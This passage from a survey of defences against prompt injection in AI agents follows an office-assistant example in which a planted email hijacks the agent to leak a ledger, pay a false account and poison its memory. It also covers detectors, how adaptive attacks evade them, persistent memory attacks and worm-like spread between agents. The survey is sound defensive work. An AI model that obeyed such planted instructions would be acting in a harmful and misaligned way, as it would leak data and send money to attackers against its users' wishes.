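The guard can also be entirely a language model. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that sees the user's request and the proposed call but not the untrusted text, and reports an attack success rate of 0.65 per cent against hand-written attacks. When the guard rejects a call, it explains why, and the agent's corrected call then runs without another check. This suits an agent that has made a mistake, but an attacker in control of the agent could submit a harmful call as the correction.

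### Approving a tool or approving a call

Many products leave the decision to the user. How much protection this gives depends on what exactly the user's approval permits.

In one of Dongol's examples, Alice's agent is supposed to read an email, wait for her to approve a reply and then send it. Her approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. The email tells the agent to send Alice's private data, and the agent does so after she approves the reply but before sending it. The monitor lets the message with her data through, then blocks the reply she wanted because the approval has been used up. Similarly, if the office assistant's user approved "a payment" in turn 5, an injected payment could use up that approval.

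In the second example, Alice approves the exact text of the reply. The injected message can now go out only if the private data matches that text. An attacker who can time the agent's messages may still learn whether they match, because the injected call would send the text one step early, but this reveals only one yes-or-no answer, much less than the data itself. With exact approval for the invoice, permission to pay £8,400 into the ledger's account can't be used to pay anyone else.

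A tool call's exact arguments don't always show what the call will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look correct, so the user needs to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

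### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't simply agree to everything.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, a result the company used to justify making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and people may read a payment more carefully than a command. Even so, a company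 that relies on its users to catch a wrong account number should expect them to do worse as they review more requests during the day.

User review can fail for reasons other than tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. One such prompt requested permission to run a setup script, identified only by name. It looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving actions to meet a deadline, so repeated approval isn't evidence of growing trust.

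Better screens do help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's original limits and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
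| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The extra information accounts for most of the improvement. The estimated gain from stating the combined effect is 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval includes zero, so the gain is uncertain. With the best screen, people still approved about one unsafe request in four. Real users see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they have less reason to stay alert.

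The agent must not write the text on the approval screen, because a compromised agent could ask the user to approve a payment "to the supplier's usual account" when the call contains a new one. Hossain and colleagues require the monitor to show the inputs it has recorded, never the agent's paraphrase, and to check again if those inputs change after the review. For turn 5, the screen could show the full account number, with a warning that it doesn't match the ledger and first appeared in an email in turn 3. This works only if the monitor has the right facts. Their monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in a test without human participants, so some would have reached the user without a warning.

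### Checks by the system that receives the request

The monitor, its labels and the approval screen are all on the agent's side of the transaction, and one mislabelled source can make all three fail. The company's accounting software or its bank can check the payment separately against its own records. In turn 5, it would compare the account number with the supplier's entry from before the session began, and hold the payment if the two differed. It should ignore any statement in the request that the agent has verified the account, because the attacker may have dictated it.

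The record has to be older than the session because the attacker may have changed it during the session. If the assistant can edit the supplier list, it could add the new account in turn 3 and pass a check against the current list in turn 5. It could also have made the change in an earlier session, so the safest arrangement is to give the assistant no permission to edit payees.

A check at the bank also covers payments that the agent doesn't make, such as one the user enters on the bank's website after the agent gives a false answer in turn 3. ROPE can't stop such a payment, just as it couldn't stop the 23 attacks in which the agent's reply did the harm. The bank still receives the payment, so it can compare the recipient's account with the company's list of approved payees.

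Even if the account matches one on the supplier list, the payment could be a second one to the right supplier or go to the wrong supplier on the list. The accounting software can catch many of these errors if it also checks for a matching purchase order and refuses to pay the same invoice twice.

### When the right value exists only in untrusted content

A first payment to a payee has no older record to match. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions in the bill. The payee's account appeared nowhere else, so ROPE refused the payment even though nobody was attacking the agent. It would also have refused an attacker's account, because a check on origin can't distinguish a genuine account number from an attacker's when both come from the same document. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE refused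 a call without any attack, 83 failed because the right value existed only in text that an outsider could have written.

Sequeira and colleagues argue that the benchmarks exaggerate this problem. They say that every prompt in AgentDojo and AgentDyn leaves the sensitive values to be filled in from untrusted content, whereas a realistic user would type at least one of them, such as the account number. Ma and colleagues' count doesn't support the claim about the prompts, since they classify 47 of the 117 tasks they used as naming every value. The claim about realistic users is doubtful for an office assistant, because a user who has to find and type the account number has already done the part of the job that matters most for security.

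SPILLWAY and Agent-Sentry let a language model decide some of these cases. This lets the agent complete more tasks, but the outcome then depends partly on how convincing the document is. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) is stricter: it lets a model extract only simple values, such as numbers and dates, from untrusted content, and accepts a value only after confirming it against trusted evidence. The confirmation is necessary because an attacker's account number is as short and well formed as the right one.

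For a new payee, somebody has to obtain that evidence outside the session. The user could phone the supplier on a number from the signed contract, not from the email, and then approve the exact account. Once the company has recorded that account, it can check later payments against the record. A company that pays the same suppliers every month will rarely need to call, but one that mostly pays new people would have to call so often that the assistant would save little work.

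## Can a takeover be detected from the agent's reasoning or actions?

Detectors can catch many takeovers, but they tend to miss a payment that is correct except for the account number. Checking where the account number came from can stop that payment even if nobody knows an attack took place. Detecting the takeover is still useful because any other hidden instructions remain in the agent's context, and they may cause harm through a tool call or an answer that no rule covers.

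Nobody can directly observe which text determined an agent's action, so detectors rely on indirect evidence: the agent's written reasoning, its proposed action, the sequence of its actions, and the model's internal activity.

### Comparing the agent's reasoning with the user's request

Many agents write a few sentences of reasoning before each tool call. A compromised agent's reasoning may reveal the attack, for example by stating that it is transferring money because of instructions on a website. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, part of an open-source security toolkit from Meta. After each step, a second language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest action, and judges whether that action pursues a goal the user didn't set.

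In one example, a user asked an agent to order Halloween costumes. A tool result contained a planted sentence, written as if by the user, asking the agent to start over and list saved apartments. The agent wrote that the user had changed their request, then called the apartment tool. Six auditor models of different sizes all flagged the call, although the smallest gave the wrong reason, objecting to the product search. The agent's reasoning openly described what it was doing but wrongly attributed the new request to the user. An auditor therefore needs the harness's record of the user's request rather than the agent's account of it.

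On Meta's own benchmark, an auditor based on Llama 4 Maverick detected over 83 per cent of hijacking attempts and raised false alarms in 2.5 per cent of harmless cases. On recorded AgentDojo runs, which used a single style of attack, it reduced the attack success rate from 17.6 to 2.9 per cent but also lowered the share of completed tasks from 47.7 to 43.1 per cent. Small auditor models were much less useful because they blocked too much legitimate work.

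AlignmentCheck would probably detect the office assistant sending out the ledger in turn 3, when the user wanted only a summary. The payment in turn 5 would be harder to detect. The agent could reason that the user wants the supplier paid, that the supplier's latest email gives an account, and that it should therefore pay £8,400 into that account. This reasoning looks sound even though the account number is false. Under AlignmentCheck's standard prompt, the auditor must also clear any action related to the user's request and assume there is no problem when in doubt. This keeps false alarms low, but the auditor could clear a payment to the wrong account because it is related to the user's request to pay the supplier.

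An auditor that reads the supplier's email could also follow the instructions in it. Chennabasappa and colleagues reduce this risk by withholding tool results from the auditor and scanning its input for known attack phrases. But without tool results, the auditor can't see the ledger, so it can't compare the account numbers. The agent may also copy planted text into its reasoning, which the auditor does read.

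An agent's assurance that it hasn't been taken over is no more reliable than its account of where a value came from. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a compromised model can invent a justification for a harmful action afterwards.

Auditors also need readable reasoning that reflects what the agent will do. Some providers hide their models' reasoning, and some agents call tools without writing any. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that the model's written reasoning is less monitorable, meaning that it is a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

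### Reading the model's internal activity

TaskTracker, a method by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, records a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) before and after the model reads outside content. A small classifier, trained on clean and attacked examples, then uses the difference to predict whether the content has drawn the model away from the user's task. The method dates from 2024, so its original results are mainly of historical interest.

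For the office assistant, such a classifier could raise an alarm in turn 3 as soon as the model had read the email, before it wrote any reasoning or called a tool. But it might also react to instructions that the model was going to ignore. The main obstacle is that companies using a commercial model over the internet can't see its activations, so the model's provider would have to run the classifier for them.

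### Analysing the run as a program

Programmers have long used software to trace how data moves through a program and find unsafe paths. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, apply this to an agent's run. Their system, AgentArmor, works in three stages:

1. It turns the run into a graph that links prompts, tool calls, their inputs and their results. The links show the order of events and which earlier text each call depends on.
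2. It adds security information about each tool and piece of data from a registry.
3. It assigns security types to the parts of the graph and checks them against a policy before the next tool runs.

AgentArmor could stop the office assistant from emailing the ledger if the policy barred sending confidential data to outside addresses. In turn 5, the graph could link the account number to the supplier's email, much as a provenance check would. But the model's output doesn't show which text influenced it, so AgentArmor has to infer some of these links and may get them wrong.

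Wang and colleagues report that AgentArmor reduced the average attack success rate to 3 per cent, with about 1 per cent less utility. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on three other models, the average attack success rate ranged from 0.5 to 2.9 per cent, but AgentArmor intervened in 9 to 11 per cent of harmless tasks. The attacks that got through were all written as tool documentation and led the agent to make valid-looking calls in a plausible order.

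A detector can also look for sequences of calls that differ from normal behaviour, but legitimate work varies too. TraceAegis, which does this, raised false alarms in 34 to 36 per cent of harmless tasks in the same tests. Such a system would also miss the redirected payment, because the sequence of calls stays the same.

### Repeating a step with something changed

Another way to find the cause of an action is to repeat the step with part of the context changed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools, but keeps the tool results. If the agent still tries to email the ledger, the user's request probably wasn't the reason.

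MELON compares each call in the normal run, c, with every call that the masked runs have produced so far, h. It raises an alarm if

sim(c, h) > θ

for any pair, where sim measures how similar the calls are and θ is a fixed threshold. It keeps the earlier masked calls because an agent with no user task may turn to the attacker's task sooner. A call in the masked run alone doesn't raise an alarm. The masked agent may obey an instruction that the real agent ignores, and stopping the real agent would then interrupt legitimate work.

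An instruction to redirect "the next invoice" could evade this test, because the masked run contains no request to pay an invoice. He et al. tested MELON on 61 selected AgentDojo cases, giving an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each case. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attack success rate on these cases rose from zero with fixed attacks to 82 per cent with the automated attacker.

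The AttriGuard system keeps the user's request and has a language model rewrite the outside content with the same facts but fewer cues to act. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. AttriGuard then repeats the agent's step with the rewritten content and the agent's real earlier actions. Keeping those actions fixed prevents harmless differences between the two runs from building up.

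AttriGuard is meant to estimate the control effect of the outside content on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability of the call with the original content and p₀(c) the probability with the weakened content. Suppose the agent proposes to email the ledger with a probability of 90 per cent after reading the original email and 1 per cent after reading the weakened version. The control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. A payment whose probability only falls from 95 to 90 per cent has a control effect of about 0.05. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard just checks whether an equivalent call appears in the second run. If the same tool appears with different inputs, a language model decides whether the proposed call still fits the user's request.

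The automated attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in 4 of the 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 6 with Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't increase the attack success rate against AttriGuard with Gemini, while the rate against MELON reached 90 per cent. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker had reduced the instruction to a hint that more information was available there, so AttriGuard's rewriting had little left to weaken.

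The supplier's email could likewise just state that the supplier has a new account. The weakened version would keep that claim, so the agent might pay the new account in both runs. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't verify whether content is authentic. They also exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the harmful action or value.

### Removing the planted text and resuming the task

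AgentSentry, which Zhang and colleagues designed to counter delayed attacks, uses both kinds of re-run and then tries to complete the user's task. Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry saves the session's state, including the user's request and the outside content. It tests the agent's next action from this saved state before the agent can carry it out.

For two of the four re-runs, AgentSentry replaces the user's request with an audit question. The question asks the model whether the content tries to direct the agent, which exact passages do so, and what action they would cause. Ordinary code then removes those passages from a copy of the content. No re-run executes a tool, so AgentSentry can test a payment without making it. If the office assistant tried to send out the ledger in turn 3, the results might look like this:

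| User's request | Supplier's email | Action the model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | As received | Email the ledger to the outside address |
| Replaced by the audit question | As received | Email the ledger to the outside address |
| Kept | Instructions removed | Summarise the email |
| Replaced by the audit question | Instructions removed | None |

AgentSentry compares complete tool calls, including every input. Let a be the agent's pending action and m the action that the audit question reveals. With p as the share of re-runs that produce an action, the two main scores are:

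- S_L = p(a | request, original email) − p(a | request, cleaned email)
- S_M = p(m | audit question, original email) − p(m | audit question, cleaned email)

Zhang and colleagues ran each version once, so each score was either 0 or 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both are 1, as they are here. S_L shows that the pending action depends on the removed passages, and S_M confirms that those passages called for the attacker's action.

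One AgentSentry example shows why the result can change from step to step. A user asked an agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it and delete the sent message. After the first two tool results, S_M was 1 but S_L was 0, because the agent was still looking up a contact and creating the event. After the third result, the agent tried to open the unread email, and both scores were 1. AgentSentry withheld the call, and the agent scheduled the lunch without reading, forwarding or deleting any email.

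AgentSentry also compares the scores across three consecutive tool results. It fits a straight line to S_M and another to S_U, which shows whether the pending action depends on the user's request. The risk is

R = ½ (max(0, −slope of S_U) + max(0, slope of S_M)).

AgentSentry raises an alarm if R is at least 0.25 and S_M was positive for at least one of those three results. If S_M goes from 0 to 0 to 1, its slope is ½ and R is at least 0.25, so AgentSentry can intervene while the pending action is still harmless. It also raises an alarm if a pending action with outside effects exactly matches one that it recently traced to planted text.

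The trend comparison matters most when the attacker changes what the agent collects but the final call still looks normal. In one set of 48 tests, planted text was meant to make agents gather too much data before sending an authorised message to the right person. Seven attacks succeeded against the full system, and 43 succeeded when Zhang and colleagues switched off the trend comparison.

After an alarm, AgentSentry removes the suspicious passages from the live context and chooses the next action again. It allows an action with outside effects only if the tool is permitted and each sensitive value is supported by the user's request, the trusted state or the remaining content. The user would still get a summary of the supplier's email in turn 3, and the removed instructions would be gone from the context by turn 5.

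Much of AgentSentry's usefulness comes from this repair. In 560 attacked office tasks with Qwen3-Max, agents completed 92.3 per cent of the user's tasks with the repair and 55.4 per cent when AgentSentry just stopped at an alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

### What the tests of AgentSentry found

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on AgentDojo, using the same three older models they had tested without defences. The ranges below cover the three models, and the attack results are averages over three attack styles.

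| Defence | Interventions in harmless tasks | ASR | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.2–38.9% | 40.2–57.7% |
| MELON | 14.4–23.7% | 1.0–1.9% | 27.8–41.1% |
| AgentArmor | 9.3–11.3% | 0.5–2.9% | 45.4–54.2% |
| AttriGuard | 20.6–25.8% | 1.5–7.3% | 67.7–74.9% |
| AgentSentry | 2.1–5.2% | 0% | 71.7–82.5% |

Across the three models, agents using AgentSentry completed an average of 76.10 per cent of tasks under attack. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, though the true success rate could be as high as 0.39 per cent. The false-alarm rates of 2.06 to 5.15 per cent are less certain because they come from only 97 harmless tasks per model. The lowest rate represents two false alarms, and the true rate for that model could be as high as 7.25 per cent. AgentSentry's developers also ran these tests themselves, comparing it with competing systems. He et al.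 report that no fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, but they used other models and left out tasks they consider beyond its scope.

AgentSentry did worse in longer sessions, where planted text took effect later, passed through saved memory or arrived in several pieces. Eleven of 96 attacks succeeded, and protection weakened as the gap between the planted text and the action grew. There is a similar gap between the supplier's email and the payment.

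Zhang and colleagues prepared 36 adaptive attacks aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. The other two presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The audit question therefore turned up no instruction to remove, and the cleaned content was the same as the original. An email that only stated the supplier's new account number could succeed against the office assistant for the same reason. All 36 attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas the automated attacker used against MELON and AttriGuard revised its text.

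AgentSentry roughly doubles the time and computation a task takes, even when there is no attack. With Qwen3-Max, the average harmless task took 38 seconds instead of 17, 8.0 model calls instead of 4.5, and about 11,700 tokens instead of 4,700.

### How many alarms are real

AgentSentry's false-alarm rate counts whole tasks, but a detector may check an agent dozens of times in one session. If each check has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is

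1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

About 64 per cent of clean sessions would then produce an alarm. To reduce this to 5 per cent, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per check. Real errors aren't fully independent, because one oddly worded document may cause several alarms, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer sessions.

He et al. warn of the same problem with AttriGuard, since every legitimate call has to pass a separate test. On travel tasks that could require up to 18 tool calls, the share that Llama 3.3 70B completed when there was no attack fell by roughly 20 per cent.

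False alarms matter even more if real takeovers are rare. Suppose attackers compromise 1 session in 1,000, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those sessions but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of clean ones. In 100,000 sessions, it would produce these results:

| | Compromised sessions | Clean sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
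| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9 per cent, are real. Catching every compromised session would raise this share only to about 2.0 per cent, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 49 per cent. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, they would need almost 850 hours to check all 5,090.

The company could raise the share of alarms that are real by checking only sessions in which the agent has read untrusted content. If those made up a tenth of all sessions and included every takeover, about 16 per cent of alarms would be real. This would help less with an office assistant that opens the inbox every morning, because more of its sessions would include untrusted content.

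Since most alarms are false, the first response should be automatic and easy to reverse. For example, the software could hold a payment, or remove suspicious text while keeping a copy of the original. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. This works only if these requests stay rare.

Responding to an alarm should cost less than the average loss it prevents. If 1.9 per cent of alarms are real and responding to a real one prevents an £8,400 theft, the average saving is about £160 per alarm. Holding a payment for an hour may well cost less than that, but closing the accounts department for a day would cost far more. Ending the session or restoring earlier data therefore requires stronger evidence than a single alarm, unless the possible loss is much larger.

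### When the alarm comes too late

An alarm can prevent only actions the agent hasn't yet taken. If the auditor detects the takeover after the office assistant has emailed the ledger, the company can still prevent the payment and the saved note, but it can't recover the ledger. The harness therefore has to hold any call that could cause serious harm until the check is finished. In one published AlignmentCheck run, two checks took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, which is a short delay for a payment but noticeable if the agent waits at every step.

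Some detectors are designed in a way that can reveal a takeover too late to stop it. Zhu and colleagues describe an older method that adds a question with a known answer to the user's request and then checks the agent's output for that answer. A missing answer suggests that something diverted the agent, but by then the agent may already have carried out the attacker's instructions.

AgentSentry usually raised its alarm at the first tool result that contained planted text, or right after it. In a smaller number of AgentDojo runs, the alarm came one or two turns later. In five cases where attackers split an instruction across several tool results, AgentSentry stopped every attack. It identified the exact step in two of them and was within one step in the other three.

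How quickly the company must detect the takeover depends on the attacker's instruction. The detector has only one step to stop the ledger from being sent, but an alarm in turn 4 would still come in time to save the £8,400.

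## How does a compromise outlast the session or reach other agents?

A compromise outlasts the session when the agent stores something the attacker wrote and a model reads it later. The third instruction in the supplier's email, to save the new account to memory, is meant to cause this. Suppose the office assistant obeys it in turn 3, and the company blocks the payment in turn 5 and closes the session. When next month's invoice arrives, the monitor finds no outside email in the fresh context and restores the payment tool. But the context already contains the attacker's account number, which is now in the assistant's own notes.

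### Routes out of the context

An attacker can use anything that a model will read after the current context has gone.

| Route | What the office assistant might leave behind | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | A note of the supplier's "new" account | The harness loads it, or the agent searches its memory |
| Summary | "The supplier has changed banks", in place of the older turns | It stays in the context, and the harness may save it |
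| File | The new account in a payments guide | The agent opens the guide, or the harness loads it |
| Scheduled task | A daily instruction to follow the supplier's latest email | A timer |
| Message to another agent | A request to update the supplier's details | The other agent reads it |

A summary can carry the attacker's text into memory without any tool call. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on agents whose harness computes the new memory from the old memory and each session's transcript. If the company revokes only the notes tool, the harness still updates the memory from a transcript that includes the supplier's email.

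Agents give some files more weight than others. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and Codex loads AGENTS.md, because users keep their standing instructions there. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe, also loads its persistent files at the start. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that OpenClaw can rewrite those files itself to adapt to its user, and that an attacker can use this ability to change its later behaviour.

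A scheduled task can expose an agent to the attacker's text when no user is present. In one *ZoneClaw* (2026) test, a harmless instruction in OpenClaw's "heartbeat" file, rather than a user's message, starts the task that exposes the agent. The test then copies the agent's stored files into a new process with no conversation history, so any later harm must come from those files.

### Storing the account and using it later

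In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of attack to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker posts code on a website that later runs in other visitors' browsers. They tested 486 cases with five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance settings. In each case the agent first received the attacker's request. The researchers then ended the session and deleted the conversation, keeping only what the agent had stored, and made an ordinary request in a new session.

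Out of N attempts, let W be the number in which the agent stored the attacker's content, I the number in which that content then entered the later context, and A the number in which it then had the effect the attacker wanted. The success rate of the whole attack is

A/N = W/N × I/W × A/I.

On average, 41.9 per cent of attempts succeeded from start to finish. Three of the models in the shopping setting show why the separate rates matter:

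| Model | Stored (W/N) | Re-entered (I/W) | Took effect (A/I) | Whole attack (A/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B have similar overall rates for opposite reasons. GLM-5.1 usually didn't store the attacker's content, but acted on it every time it came back. Llama-3.1-8B stored nearly all of it but later didn't act on most of it.

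Where the agent stored the content also mattered. Content that the harness always loads re-entered the context every time, while content that the agent had to search for re-entered about half the time, mostly because the agent didn't search. False facts worked in 73.6 per cent of attempts, changes to the agent's actions in 35.5 per cent and changes to its preferences in 6.8 per cent. A wrong account number for a supplier is a false fact, and the agent has no reason to weigh it against its goals.

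Storage also gives the attacker repeated chances. Suppose the note about the new account re-enters the context for half of all invoices and takes effect in 65 per cent of those cases. Each payment then has a 32.5 per cent chance of going to the attacker. If the invoices are independent, the chance that at least one of the next three payments does is 1 − 0.675³, or about 69 per cent.

Xie and colleagues tested four open-source detectors on these attacks. The detectors flagged at most 14.8 per cent of the attacks when the agent first received them and at most 36.2 per cent when it later read the stored text.

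### How hard it is to get an agent to write

The supplier's email might fail at the first stage. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in an invented user's workspace and reports that outside content rarely got the agents to overwrite their own memory files. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the study because it comes from preliminary attempts, with no success rates given. But the workspace's rules told the agents to save anything useful without asking, which should have made the attack easier.

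Xie and colleagues' agents stored the attacker's content 77.4 per cent of the time. The two studies used different models. Xie and colleagues also gave the agent the attacker's request directly, whereas the supplier's instructions are hidden in an email that the user only wants summarised. The agents may also guard a file of standing instructions more carefully than an ordinary note. The office assistant has a tool for saving notes, so its risk of storing the account is probably between the two results.

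In their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues put the malicious instructions into the files themselves. One instruction was to add code that prints the user's private key, another was to install an outdated package with known flaws, and a third was to recommend a particular credit card. They ran an ordinary task that could trigger the instruction, then an unrelated task, then a second task that could trigger it. They ran this sequence ten times for each combination.

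| Model | Average ASR over both triggering tasks | Instruction still in the files at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Every time, Opus 4.7 refused to add the key-printing code but left the instruction in place. When it recognised the credit card rule as an injection, it usually asked the user whether to delete the rule. Such caution about editing someone's files is reasonable, but a weaker model that opens the same workspace later may follow the instructions left there. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but in one case it moved the installation instruction into AGENTS.md, which the harness loads in every session.

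An agent's own work can also strengthen the attack. Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60 per cent of first tasks and 100 per cent of second ones, though the exact rates are uncertain because each combination had only ten trials. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code from the first task, which made the same lines look like normal practice in the project. Removing the instruction alone would have left that code in place.

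### How long stored text keeps working

Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of memory. One was a sliding window, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest, so an ordinary injection disappears once enough new text comes in. Their attack told the agent to keep returning to the attacker's web page, and each visit put the injected text back into the window. It remained there throughout 20 unrelated tasks.

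The other kind, retrieval memory, keeps everything but shows the model only the entries most similar to the current request. Yang and colleagues worded their text to resemble many subjects, and about 23 of the top 50 entries retrieved for unrelated tasks were malicious. But they had exposed the agent to the attacker's content in 300 rounds, far more exposure than one supplier's email would provide. The office assistant's attacker needs neither the broad wording nor the repeated exposure, because a note about the supplier's account is already similar to a request to pay that supplier.

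About 77 per cent of attacks succeeded when the agents stored raw history, compared with about 15 per cent or less when they stored lessons or reflections. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether malicious preferences reached memory and whether they later took effect. Summarising reduced the share that reached memory from nearly all to between 61 and 64 per cent, but every preference that did reach memory still worked.

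One attack stored a preference for a risky tool over a safe one in the agent's memory. In later tasks with no conversation history, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool at least 97.2 per cent of the time, but never chose it without the malicious memory. The effect lasted through more than 30 rounds of harmless tasks. It also returned after users corrected the agent in conversation, because the correction left the stored preference in place.

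These rates are well above the 35.5 per cent that Xie and colleagues found for changed actions. This may be because Xu and colleagues' default prompt told the agent to prioritise stored preferences, although removing that sentence only lowered the rate to 94.4 per cent with two of the models. It may also be easier to change which of two equivalent tools an agent chooses than to make it take an unwanted action.

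### Instructions split across files

An attacker can also split an instruction across files so that no single file looks malicious. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a project note says that release reports need a short diagnostic block. A later configuration file defines that block as text copied from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent puts private text into a shared document.

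Tan and colleagues' benchmark, ClawTrojan, contains 339 such attacks in a simulated workspace. GPT-5.4 carried out 95.5 per cent of the malicious steps, although it resisted every attack in the subset of AgentDojo they tried. That rate doesn't estimate how often a new attack would work, because they had already tested each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired the ones that failed. The comparison still shows that a model can pass a test of single-session injections and fail when the injected text comes from its own workspace.

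Defences that examine one action at a time made little difference. MELON left the rate at 92.6 per cent, and an adapted version of CaMeL reduced it to 74.3 per cent.

### Cases in deployed products

These experiments all used simulated data, even when the agent was a real product. Gadgil and colleagues describe a persistent compromise that Cisco demonstrated in Claude Code as people use it. A malicious software package changed the agent's global memory files and a setting that takes effect whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes affected every project and survived reboots. Anthropic closed this route in version 2.1.50. Because the attacker got in through a package rather than a prompt injection, the case shows how long a memory compromise can last but not that an email could cause one.

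The researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an injection that reached ChatGPT's memory. The stored instructions made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outside server. According to *Memory Poisoning in AI Agents*, by the security vendor Akto, OpenAI first treated the report as a safety concern rather than a security flaw, then blocked the route by which the data left. Criminals have also used the method. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that distributed malicious add-ons that wrote themselves into OpenClaw's memory files.

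### From one agent to another

Suppose the company also has a purchasing agent, and the office assistant tells it that the supplier has changed banks. The purchasing agent has never read the supplier's email, and the message comes from a colleague's assistant. If the message also asks the recipient to pass it on, the attack can spread by itself. Lee and Tiwari named this "prompt infection" in 2024. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the first compromised agent may belong to another organisation, in which case the company can't see how the attack reached it.

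*AgentWorm* (2026) tested how a compromise can outlast a session and spread to other agents, using OpenClaw. One message persuades an agent to write the attacker's text into its start-up file. After a restart, the agent treats that text as its own standing instructions and passes it to agents it meets. If another agent hesitates or asks a question, the infected agent writes a follow-up with more justification.

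*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports results from 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network. The full attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time. In all 90 trials that tested persistence, the injected text survived five restarts once it was in the start-up file. When the text travelled as a link or an add-on, it reached more than four further agents on average, in chains capped at five. When agents had to repeat it in their own words, it degraded and reached three.

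Infections don't always spread this effectively. *Mind Viruses* (2026) connected agents in pairs to exchange text messages, and in one example the infection rate had fallen to about 16 per cent by the third agent in the chain. At that rate, an infected agent would have to talk to more than six others, on average, for the number of infections to keep growing. A small company with two or three agents is unlikely to suffer an epidemic, but one infection passed to the purchasing agent would be enough to lose the £8,400.

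Finding the first compromised agent may not end the attack. In an experiment in *INFA-Guard* (2026), the agents that started the attack were detected and repaired, but the agents they had already misled kept spreading the harmful information, and the group still failed.

### Controls on writing, and what they cost

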